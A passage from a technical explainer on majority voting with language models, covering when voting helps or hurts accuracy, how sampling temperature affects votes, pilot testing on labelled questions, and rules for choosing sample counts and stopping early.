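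These results come from small models that do not reason at length, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA's question writers also designed the wrong options to be plausible, which makes shared errors more likely. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models but could not test them properly through hosted services on a small budget. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, used up limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens without giving a single answer. The study does not establish how often voting lowers accuracy for reasoning models.

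### Why simple gates did not find the right questions

If users could tell in advance which questions voting would harm, they could take a single sample on those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna calculated the potential gain by using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64. This raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimated a more realistic gain over a single sample of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

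Bahuguna then tested two rules, or gates, that do not need an answer key. The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it used a 64-sample vote. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better. The gate used 63% as many samples as always using 64 for Qwen, and 71% as many for Llama.

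The gate's design accounts for much of this result. When six or more of the first eight samples agree, a vote over all 64 will usually return the same answer. Stopping early therefore saves samples but rarely changes the answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Agreement was also a weak guide to correctness. When at least 75% of all samples for a question agreed, Qwen's most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time. Llama's was correct only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when agreement was below 50%. Bahuguna does not explain this pattern.

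The second gate used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It drew four samples and returned their most common answer if the average entropy was low. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. On the 151 held-out questions, it scored 31.8% for Qwen, the same as both a single sample and a full vote. For Llama, it scored 30.5%, within 0.1 points of a full vote. Bahuguna chose the entropy threshold on these same questions, so these scores are optimistic.

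The entropy gate failed partly because it averaged entropy over the whole output, which mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Qwen's outputs were about 600 tokens long on average, and only one token was the answer letter.

Bahuguna therefore also measured Qwen's confidence at the answer letter itself, by comparing its log-probability with that of the next-best option. Qwen was still extremely confident in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, with a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Correct samples had large margins slightly more often than wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but not detectably so among samples for the same question. The model's reasoning seems to have settled the answer by the time it writes the letter, whether or not that reasoning is sound. Bahuguna did not build a gate from this measure, so it might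 still be useful in a more elaborate rule.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Average accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues reported this in 2024 for GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to check against evidence, the vote's accuracy rose at first and then declined as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000.

They attributed the pattern to a mix of easy and hard questions. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On a hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was always wrong.

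As more samples are added, voting can raise overall accuracy before lowering it. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that 60% of the questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4. With five samples, the vote is already 97% accurate on the easy questions and has little left to gain. The hard questions are closer to an even split, so accuracy on them falls more slowly than it rises on the easy ones, and it keeps falling after those gains have leveled off.

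| Samples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 85.0% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Hard questions | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% | 0% |
| All questions | 67.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 60% |

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of calls in such cases. If a share α of the questions is easy, with accuracy p₁, and the rest are hard, with accuracy p₂, the best number is approximately

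2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the numbers above, this gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five samples. Voting accuracy approaches the modal ceiling as the number of samples grows, but it can be higher with fewer samples. Here the ceiling is 60%, and both a single sample and small votes are more accurate than that.

A mixture of easy and hard questions does not always produce a visible decline in accuracy. Bahuguna found that question difficulty varied widely in GPQA Diamond, but Qwen's average accuracy on the held-out questions varied by only about half a point across the vote sizes tested. Bahuguna also rebuilt a method for estimating the best number of calls from a few samples per question, based on Chen and colleagues' approach. The method seemed at first to beat a simpler rule, but its advantage depended on which samples the program drew,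 and Bahuguna withdrew the claim.

### Running a pilot test

Because convergence to the modal answer doesn't depend on which answer is correct, unlabelled samples cannot show whether voting helps. A pilot needs questions from the actual task with known answers, ideally a hundred or more. The procedure is short:

1. Fix the model, prompt, temperature, parser and tie rule that the real system will use.
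2. Draw about 40 samples per question and record how many gave each answer.
3. For each question, calculate the share of samples that are correct, whether the most common answer is correct, and whether any sample is correct.
4. Average these three figures over all the questions.

The averages estimate single-sample accuracy, the accuracy of a 40-sample vote, and coverage. The vote accuracy also estimates the modal ceiling, but only roughly if many questions have two leading answers with similar probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45, a 40-sample vote still picks the correct answer about a quarter of the time, although that rate approaches zero as the number of samples grows. These close questions are worth counting separately because more samples could change their results.

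The same samples can also be used to estimate the accuracy of smaller votes. Gui and colleagues prove that averaging the vote's result over every subset of, say, nine stored samples gives an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a fresh nine-sample vote. Their algorithm computes this average from the answer counts, without going through each subset. Plotting the estimates against vote size would reveal a peak like the one at five samples above.

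What to do next depends on how the three averages compare. Suppose a single sample scores 62%, the vote 71% and coverage is 90%. Voting then adds about nine points, and the user can look for the smallest number of samples that keeps most of that gain. If the vote scores only 62% but coverage is still 90%, then on 28% of the questions the correct answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. More votes will not fix this, but a test suite or another way of checking answers might. If coverage is also close to 62%, the model is giving nearly the same answers every time, and the user needs a different prompt, a better model or longer reasoning. If the vote scores below a single sample, the user is better off without voting.

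The baseline should be whatever the user would otherwise deploy. If that is greedy decoding, the pilot should include one greedy output per question, since a single random sample can be less accurate. Coverage is not very informative on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives at least one correct answer in ten tries about 94% of the time.

A small pilot can detect only large gains. In the ten-question example above, the average gain was four points, but individual questions changed by either −20 or +40 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the average gain is 2.9 points, so a measured gain of four points could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval around that gain would exclude zero only with about 210 questions or more. Drawing more samples per question would barely help,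 because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between questions.

Trying many setups on the same questions and reporting the best one makes the result look better than it is. Li and Long tested this with 25 setups of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K. For each random split of the data, they picked the setup with the fewest errors on one part and calculated a standard 95% upper limit for its error rate. Its error rate on the other part exceeded that limit in 22.5% of splits, instead of the intended 5%. The simplest remedy is to choose the setup on one half of the labelled questions and measure it on the other.

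Li and Long's own method can use the same questions for both purposes, but its margin of error is wider. In a test with four vote sizes and 659 labelled problems, it guaranteed an error rate below 10.9% for a setup whose measured error rate on new problems was 3.9%.

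## Setting the temperature

A pilot test measures a vote at one temperature. Changing the temperature changes how often the model gives each answer, so it can change how much voting helps and which answer wins.

### From one token to a whole solution

The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies the softmax function. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

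For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The odds between two tokens are exp(d / T), where d is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature, so halving the temperature squares the odds. If d = 1, the first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Software can't divide by zero, so it treats T = 0 as greedy decoding.

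Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long reasoning path. Suppose a solution involves 20 choices like this one, and the least likely token is a mistake each time. The model avoids all 20 mistakes 73% of the time at T = 0.5, 15% of the time at T = 1 and 2% of the time at T = 2.

In practice, a model's mistakes depend on one another, because it continues from whatever it has already written. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, simulated this with tokens that are either proper or improper. If the current chance of an improper token is p, choosing one raises the chance for the next token to 1 − (1 − p)^α. Choosing a proper token lowers it to p^α, though never below its starting value. With α = 2 and p = 10%, one improper token raises the chance to 19%, and a second to 34%.

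The simulation has 10 proper tokens with logits around 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a logit of −10. If all the proper logits are exactly 0, the starting chance of an improper token is 0.2% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 42% at T = 1.2. Each improper token is very unlikely, but there are so many that quality can collapse over a narrow range of temperatures.

Truncation removes most of these tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation adds tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their total probability reaches p. In an example from Google Cloud, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only A and B. In the simulation above, keeping the top 40 tokens would leave 30 improper ones and cut the starting chance of choosing one at T = 1.2 from 42% to less than 0.1%. Truncation is less effective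 in a real model, where a wrong number or operator can rank just behind the right one.

Temperature and top-p interact because the software usually applies the temperature first. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 1 and all three at T = 2. Temperatures can therefore be compared fairly only under the same truncation settings. The best temperature with truncation may be too high without it.

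### Too little randomness and too much

At T = 0, every sample follows almost the same path, which leaves few differing answers to vote on. Hosted models still vary slightly at this setting, which *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) attributes to rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The paper measured how much a model's judgements of other models' responses improve when eight judgements are combined. A single judgement was 71% to 73% accurate at every temperature tested, but combining eight raised accuracy by 4.6 points at T = 0 and by 9.8 points at T = 1.

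A higher temperature can make each sample worse but still improve the vote. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), which compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a task of making decisions under uncertainty, raising the temperature lowered the performance of single answers but improved votes over three and five answers.

Du and colleagues measured the trade-off for majority voting on 200 MATH problems, using 13 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose with temperature to a single peak and then fell. For a Mistral model they examined in detail, the best temperature range rose with the number of samples in the vote but changed little beyond 32. The table shows how much accuracy a 128-sample vote lost on average compared with using each model's best temperature.

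| Fixed temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (points) | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

The best temperature also depended on training. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task, whose output deteriorates only at higher temperatures. Their experiments limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, so these ranges may not suit reasoning models, which produce much longer outputs.

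No temperature helps much on tasks that require knowledge the model lacks. *SecLog-Bench* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on identifying the stage of a cyberattack from computer logs. It compared a single answer at T = 0 with votes over up to five answers at T = 0.3 and 0.7. The best setting raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.85 points, to 25.00%, and no setting improved Llama's.

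### Which kind of diversity changes a vote

Samples can differ in their wording, method or final answer, but voting counts only the final answers. Ten differently worded solutions to Henry's bike trip that all end in 40 count as ten votes for 40. Solutions by either of the two valid methods count as votes for 25.

Different methods still matter indirectly, because they can change how often each answer appears. Suppose the model's first step on Henry's trip is one of three:

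- subtracting only the first 20 miles, with probability 0.45, which leads to the wrong answer, 40;
- subtracting both distances, with probability 0.30, which leads to 25;
- placing the second stop at mile 45, with probability 0.25, which also leads to 25.

At T = 1, the correct answer has a total probability of 0.55 and wins a large vote. If the first step depends on a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them so that they sum to 1. The wrong first step then has a probability of 0.57, so a large vote returns 40 instead of the correct answer.

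Measuring diversity in the text alone can mislead. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models that complete tasks through a series of actions, running 20 questions five times each. All four produced more distinct action sequences as the temperature rose. But different sequences can end in the same answer, so the number of distinct sequences does not show how much voting would improve accuracy.

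### Average accuracy can hide differences on hard questions

Early results suggested that the exact temperature hardly mattered. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used T = 0.5 for UL2-20B and LaMDA-137B and T = 0.7 for PaLM-540B and GPT-3, with top-k truncation at 40 tokens for all but GPT-3. They also varied the temperature, top-k and top-p for PaLM-540B on GSM8K, and concluded that self-consistency was robust to these choices. Later researchers cite Renze and Guven's 2024 study of temperature and problem solving as evidence that temperature makes little difference to reasoning within a certain range. Both results concern obsolete models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

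Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that an average that stays flat across temperatures can hide large differences on individual questions. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 1,024 samples at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, and one at temperature 0. The questions came from AIME 2024 and 2025, the hardest level of MATH-500, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Hi-ToM (puzzles about what characters in a story believe).

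Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, because easy questions, which the model solved at any temperature, dominated the average. But some hard questions had correct samples at one temperature and none at another. The table shows each model's coverage, first with 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 and then with the samples from all temperatures combined.

| Coverage (%) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500, hardest | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
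|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 | 97.0 → 97.8 | 32.6 → 40.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 → 36.7 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 88.1 → 94.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 | 71.5 → 82.5 |

The average gain was 7.3 points, but reaching it took about 12 times as many samples and requires a way to recognise a correct answer. On one AIME problem, which asks how many zeros sin(7π sin 5x) has between 0 and 2π, Qwen3-4B was correct in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Two correct samples are enough for the problem to count as covered, but they would almost never win a majority vote.

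Chance can also make a question look solvable at only one temperature, as that problem shows. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 samples would contain no correct answer about 13% of the time. To test whether extra samples alone could explain the gain, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per question from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025. After GPT-5 checked the reasoning and rejected lucky guesses, the larger set had solved no more questions than 1,024 samples had. Spreading the same number of samples across several temperatures raised coverage by 6.67 percentage points, or two of the 30 questions. Temperature therefore seems to have an effect of its own, but this comparison used one model and very few questions.

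### A vote that saves samples on easy questions

Wu and colleagues reduced the cost with a multi-temperature vote. They dropped the temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, because higher temperatures could also produce the solutions found there. In each round, the program draws one new sample per question at each remaining temperature. It then makes two checks:

1. Within each temperature, at least 80% of the samples must agree on an answer.
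2. Across temperatures, all the winning answers must be the same.

If a question passes both checks, the program classes it as easy and stops sampling. Otherwise, it draws another round. After ten rounds, for example, at least eight answers at each temperature would have to match, and the matching answer would have to be the same at every temperature. The vote is used only to decide when to stop, and a separate checker still has to find any correct samples.

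For Qwen3-8B, dropping three of the 12 temperatures and stopping early reduced the number of samples by 54.4% on MATH-500 and 31.6% on each AIME paper, without losing any coverage. Much of the saving came from dropping the temperatures, which by itself cuts sampling by 25%. For Qwen3-0.6B on AIME, the total saving was 25.0%, so early stopping seems to have contributed nothing.

Early stopping can also miss correct solutions. On Hi-ToM, coverage for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 55.0% with full sampling to 42.0% with early stopping. The samples presumably agreed on wrong answers at every temperature, so sampling stopped before the model produced the rare correct ones.

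### One well-chosen temperature or several

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested whether mixing temperatures still beats using a single temperature chosen for the number of samples. They used four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and Hi-ToM, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They then calculated the mix that gave the highest coverage.

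The best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Choosing a different single temperature for each number of samples removed most of this advantage. An even spread across temperatures was only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when there is a checker but no data for tuning.

A simplified case shows why a compromise temperature does so well. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. A sample solves each question with probability P at that question's best temperature and always fails at the other's. At a temperature in between, a sample solves either question with a lower probability C. Splitting K samples evenly between the two best temperatures solves each question with probability 1 − (1 − P)^(K/2), while drawing all K at the compromise temperature solves it with probability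 1 − (1 − C)^K. When P and C are small, splitting is better only if P is more than about twice C, because splitting draws half the samples at a temperature that never solves the question.

With P = 0.02, C = 0.012 and 100 samples, splitting solves each question 64% of the time and the compromise does so 70% of the time. If C is only 0.008, the compromise's success rate falls to 55% and splitting is better. Orly and colleagues found that the ranges of useful temperatures overlapped substantially even for hard questions, which favours the compromise.

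Orly and colleagues also found that temperature matters most for questions that take roughly as many samples to solve as the user plans to draw. The model solves much easier questions at almost any sensible temperature and fails much harder ones at all of them. A temperature chosen with ten samples may therefore be wrong for a thousand. These results concern coverage, and the study did not test majority votes.

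### Choosing a temperature without labelled answers

Du and colleagues developed a method called TURN that chooses a temperature from the model's outputs alone. It uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which rises with temperature. For the three-token example, it is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2. TURN works as follows:

1. Pick a random question from the task and generate one output at each candidate temperature, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
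2. Calculate the average entropy per token in each output.
3. Repeat with more random questions and average the results for each temperature.
4. Take the logarithm of these averages and find the lowest temperature at which the curve starts to bend upwards.
5. Use that temperature for a majority vote, or add 0.1 if a verifier will choose the best sample.

The fourth step finds the temperature at which entropy's percentage growth starts to rise. Suppose average entropy is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 1.50 at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0. The successive increases are 25%, 20%, 17%, 71% and 150%. The percentage falls until T = 0.8 and then rises, so TURN chooses 0.8.

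Higher temperatures raise entropy even when the text is sound, so Du and colleagues checked whether this effect alone explained the sudden rise. They fixed the text to the greedy output and recalculated its entropy at higher temperatures. The entropy stayed low, which suggests that the sudden rise occurs because the sampled text itself deteriorates.

On MATH, TURN chose a temperature with accuracy within two points of the best for 12 of 13 models. Its accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the best, compared with 0.8 points for always using T = 0.7. That half-point difference is one problem in 200, so most users of similar models would lose little by choosing 0.7. TURN is more useful for a model that may need an unusual temperature, such as one fine-tuned on the task. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40 outputs at each candidate temperature were enough to keep the average loss to 0.2 points.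 With 16 candidates from 0 to 1.5, that is 640 outputs.

TURN only finds the temperature at which the text starts to deteriorate, so it gives no sign of whether the answers are right.

### Diversity from prompts and training

In the 2022 experiments, varying the prompt helped much less than random sampling, but the choice of prompt still affected accuracy. With self-consistency, PaLM-540B scored between 70.4% and 74.4% on GSM8K across three differently written sets of prompt examples.

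Training can limit how much any of these methods achieve. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) describes diversity collapse, in which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate a model's outputs on a few strategies. More samples then tend to repeat the same errors. Raising the temperature is an imprecise remedy. If a single token decides between two methods and the rarer one has a probability of 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases that to only about 1%, while adding randomness to every other step.

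Mode-conditioning instead trains the model so that the user can choose the method, or mode. The developer either trains a separate model for each mode or trains one model to associate each mode with a label at the start of the prompt. The user then draws half the samples from each. If the modes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the coverage of k samples is

1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) · (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

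If one mode succeeds 10% of the time and the other never does, 20 samples split evenly between them give 65% coverage. An ordinary model that picks each mode half the time has nearly the same coverage, 64%. But if it picks the working mode only 5% of the time, coverage falls to 10%. Splitting samples evenly therefore helps mostly on questions where the model strongly prefers a mode that fails.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan tested this on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 10, 10, 4 and 6 make 16 as (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. They trained Qwen2.5 models on worked examples of depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts before trying another, and breadth-first search, which advances several lines together. After standard training, the models mostly used one kind of search on many individual problems, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both.

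With 1,024 samples, training separate models for the two kinds of search raised coverage by up to 8 points on 500 randomly chosen problems, and by up to 20 points on problems where one kind of search almost always failed. Single-sample accuracy was about the same or slightly lower. In a further experiment on mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on solutions from two teacher models, with each teacher treated as a mode. Mode-conditioning needed only 256 samples to match the coverage that standard training reached with 1,024.

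An even split between two modes can be less helpful for a vote. Suppose one mode gives the correct answer 60% of the time and scatters its errors, while the other gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. Overall, 35% of samples are correct and 40% give that wrong answer, so a vote over many samples fails. Yet 20 samples would almost certainly include the correct answer at least once.

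### Models with a fixed temperature

Several providers of reasoning models now restrict the temperature or discourage users from changing it:

- Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, the later Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and future generations will reject requests that include them.
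- OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* list the same three settings as no longer supported for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, silently ignores them. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a user who had followed Anthropic's own guide reported that non-default values cause an error.
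- In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.
- Moonshot AI does not allow users of kimi-k2.6 to change the temperature or top-p, which it fixes at 0.95. It also limits each request to one output, so a user who wants 20 samples has to send 20 requests.

Users cannot tune the temperature of these models, but they can still run a vote if repeated requests give different outputs. They can also vary the prompt or the number of samples. Users who run models with downloadable weights on their own hardware can set the temperature themselves.

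A service that silently ignores the temperature setting can also make an experiment misleading. Accuracy will look almost the same at every requested temperature, and the user may conclude that the model is robust to temperature when the temperature never changed.

### Tuning on a small labelled set

Where the temperature is adjustable, a user can extend the pilot test to compare a few values:

1. Check that the setting works. Send the same question about 20 times at a very low temperature and 20 times at a high one, and see whether the outputs become more varied.
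2. Keep the pilot's other settings, and fix the truncation and length limit as well.
3. Choose three or four candidates, including the developer's recommended value. For a model without one, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 are reasonable starting points.
4. Repeat the pilot's 40 samples per question at each temperature, using the same questions throughout.
5. Estimate the accuracy of a vote of the intended size at each temperature. If a reliable checker will choose the answer, estimate coverage instead.
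6. Count the outputs that have no readable answer or reach the length limit, since a high temperature can increase both.
7. Keep the recommended value unless another is clearly better, and test the final choice on questions not used to make it.

With 100 questions and four temperatures, this takes 16,000 outputs. Suppose it gives the following results:

| Temperature | One sample | Five-sample vote | 40-sample vote |
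|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 67% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 63% | 70% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| 1.3 | 48% | 58% | 66% |

Someone who chose the temperature by single-sample accuracy would pick 0.4 and lose several points in a vote. For a vote of either size, 0.7 and 1.0 are too close to tell which is better, so the user could choose either. If the 40-sample vote is right only at 1.0 on five questions and only at 0.7 on four, the one-point difference has a standard error of about three points.

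## Choosing the number of samples and when to stop

The right number of samples depends on their purpose. Bay and Yearick distinguish three aims: returning one answer by vote, finding at least one correct answer for a checker to pick out, and measuring a model's average score on a benchmark. Voting requires enough samples for the most common answer to lead reliably, and further samples add nothing. Measuring a benchmark average benefits little from more than about two samples per question.

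The number of samples needed to find a correct answer depends only on how often the model is right. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, all n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) samples. That is 59 samples if p is 5% and 299 if p is 1%.

### How the gap between the top two answers sets the number

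A vote goes wrong, in the sense of missing the modal answer, when another answer catches up with it by chance. Let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The probability that the runner-up has at least as many votes after n samples is at most

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ⁿ

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, include this bound among several for majority votes. The proof takes four steps:

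1. Give each sample a weight of √(p₁/p₂) if it votes for the runner-up, √(p₂/p₁) if it votes for the modal answer, and 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply the weights of all n samples. The product is at least 1 whenever the runner-up ties or leads.
3. The expected weight of one sample is 2√(p₁p₂) + 1 − p₁ − p₂, which equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². The samples are independent, so the expected product is this number to the power n.
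4. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its expected value.

If the most likely answer has probability 0.5 and the runner-up 0.2, each sample multiplies the bound by 0.932, and the bound falls below 5% at 43 samples. The table compares this with an older bound that uses only the gap p₁ − p₂, and with a normal approximation, which is closer to the number of samples actually needed.

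| Top two probabilities | Older bound | Bound above | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 67 | 43 | 18 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 150 | 117 | 51 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 600 | 537 | 241 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 600 | 296 | 133 |

The last two rows have the same gap, but the last row needs about half as many samples because fewer votes go to the two leading answers, so the difference between their vote counts fluctuates less. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025) therefore argue in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* that (√p₁ − √p₂)² is a better measure of the model's confidence than the plain gap. They also prove that for votes with many samples, the error falls exponentially at this rate, even if the model can give a huge number of rare answers.

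Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide, drawing about as many samples as the "effective number of answers", 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. This can mislead when two answers are close. A question with answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an effective number of 2.4, and one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 has 3.0, yet the first needs about 13 times as many samples as the second.

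Across a set of questions, the error falls much more slowly than on any one of them, because questions whose leading answers are almost equally likely need many more samples than the others. In simulated sets of questions where the model's most likely answer was correct, Feng and colleagues found that the remaining error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. This is a reason to vary the number of samples by question.

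### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

The user does not know p₁ and p₂ in advance, but the votes reveal them gradually. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, used this in Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every sample whether to continue:

1. Draw a sample and add its answer to the count.
2. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the two most common answers so far.
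3. Treat the leader's true share of the votes between those two answers as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After the votes, this share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution.
4. Calculate the probability that the share is above one half.
5. Stop and return the leader if this probability exceeds 0.95. Otherwise draw another sample, up to a maximum such as 40.

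When all the samples agree, the probability in step 4 is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1). The program continues after three matching answers, which give 0.9375, and stops after a fourth, which gives 0.969. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six, because five votes give only 0.9375 and six give 0.965. If the runner-up has two votes, the leader needs eight.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models that are now obsolete. On average, it used 3.3 times fewer samples than a vote with a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. On mathematics problems, the average number of samples fell from 40 to 13.8. The rule needed more samples when a model's answers varied more, averaging 10.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 21.7 for the weaker Vicuna-13B. Calculating the Beta probability takes about 0.03 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time to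 generate an answer.

Even with a 0.95 threshold, the error rate on a question can exceed 5%, because the program checks repeatedly and can stop when a chance run of samples favors the less common answer. Suppose that two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The program stops on the less common one after four straight votes 4.1% of the time, and at six votes to one another 1.8% of the time. These cases total 5.9%, and later checks add more.

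### Checking in windows

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler rule, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which draws samples in windows of five (eight for MATH) and stops when all the answers in one window match. If no window is unanimous, it votes over all the samples. An answer with probability 0.9 fills a given window of five 59% of the time, compared with 3% for an answer with probability 0.5.

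The table shows accuracy in percent, with the number of samples in brackets. The last column shows results for a plain vote with the same average number of samples as early stopping.

| Model and task | Full vote | Early stopping | Smaller plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 89.29 (40) | 89.29 (7.98) | 89.07 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 85.69 (40) | 85.67 (14.65) | 84.82 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 60.32 (64) | 60.32 (42.40) | 59.98 |
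| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 7.68 (64) | 7.68 (62.48) | 7.68 |

Most of the 80% saving for GPT-4 on GSM8K arose because 40 samples were far more than the task needed. A fixed vote of about eight samples would have saved as much and lost only 0.22 points. The reported savings of adaptive methods therefore depend heavily on the size of the vote they are compared with. On difficult problems, where the model's answers rarely agree, the stopping rule saves almost nothing.

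Feng and colleagues also point out that the rule returns the answer from the unanimous window even if another answer has more votes overall. Suppose two windows on Henry's bike trip each contain four votes for 25 and one for 40, and a third contains five votes for 40. The program returns 40, although 25 leads by eight votes to seven. A program can easily avoid this flaw by returning the answer with the most votes overall.

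### Sharing a budget across many questions

Both rules treat each question separately, so the total cost is unpredictable. Someone with a thousand questions and a fixed budget can instead give each new sample to the question that needs it most. Feng and colleagues' Blend-ASC does this as follows:

1. Score every question by Adaptive-Consistency's probability, and rank the questions from least to most certain.
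2. Make a second ranking with a stricter score, whose stopping rule provably uses close to the minimum number of samples when the target error is very small.
3. Combine the rankings, relying on the first at the start and shifting steadily to the second as the budget runs out.
4. Draw one sample for the question with the lowest combined rank, skipping any question that has already had more than 16 times the average number.
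5. Update the scores and repeat until the budget is spent.

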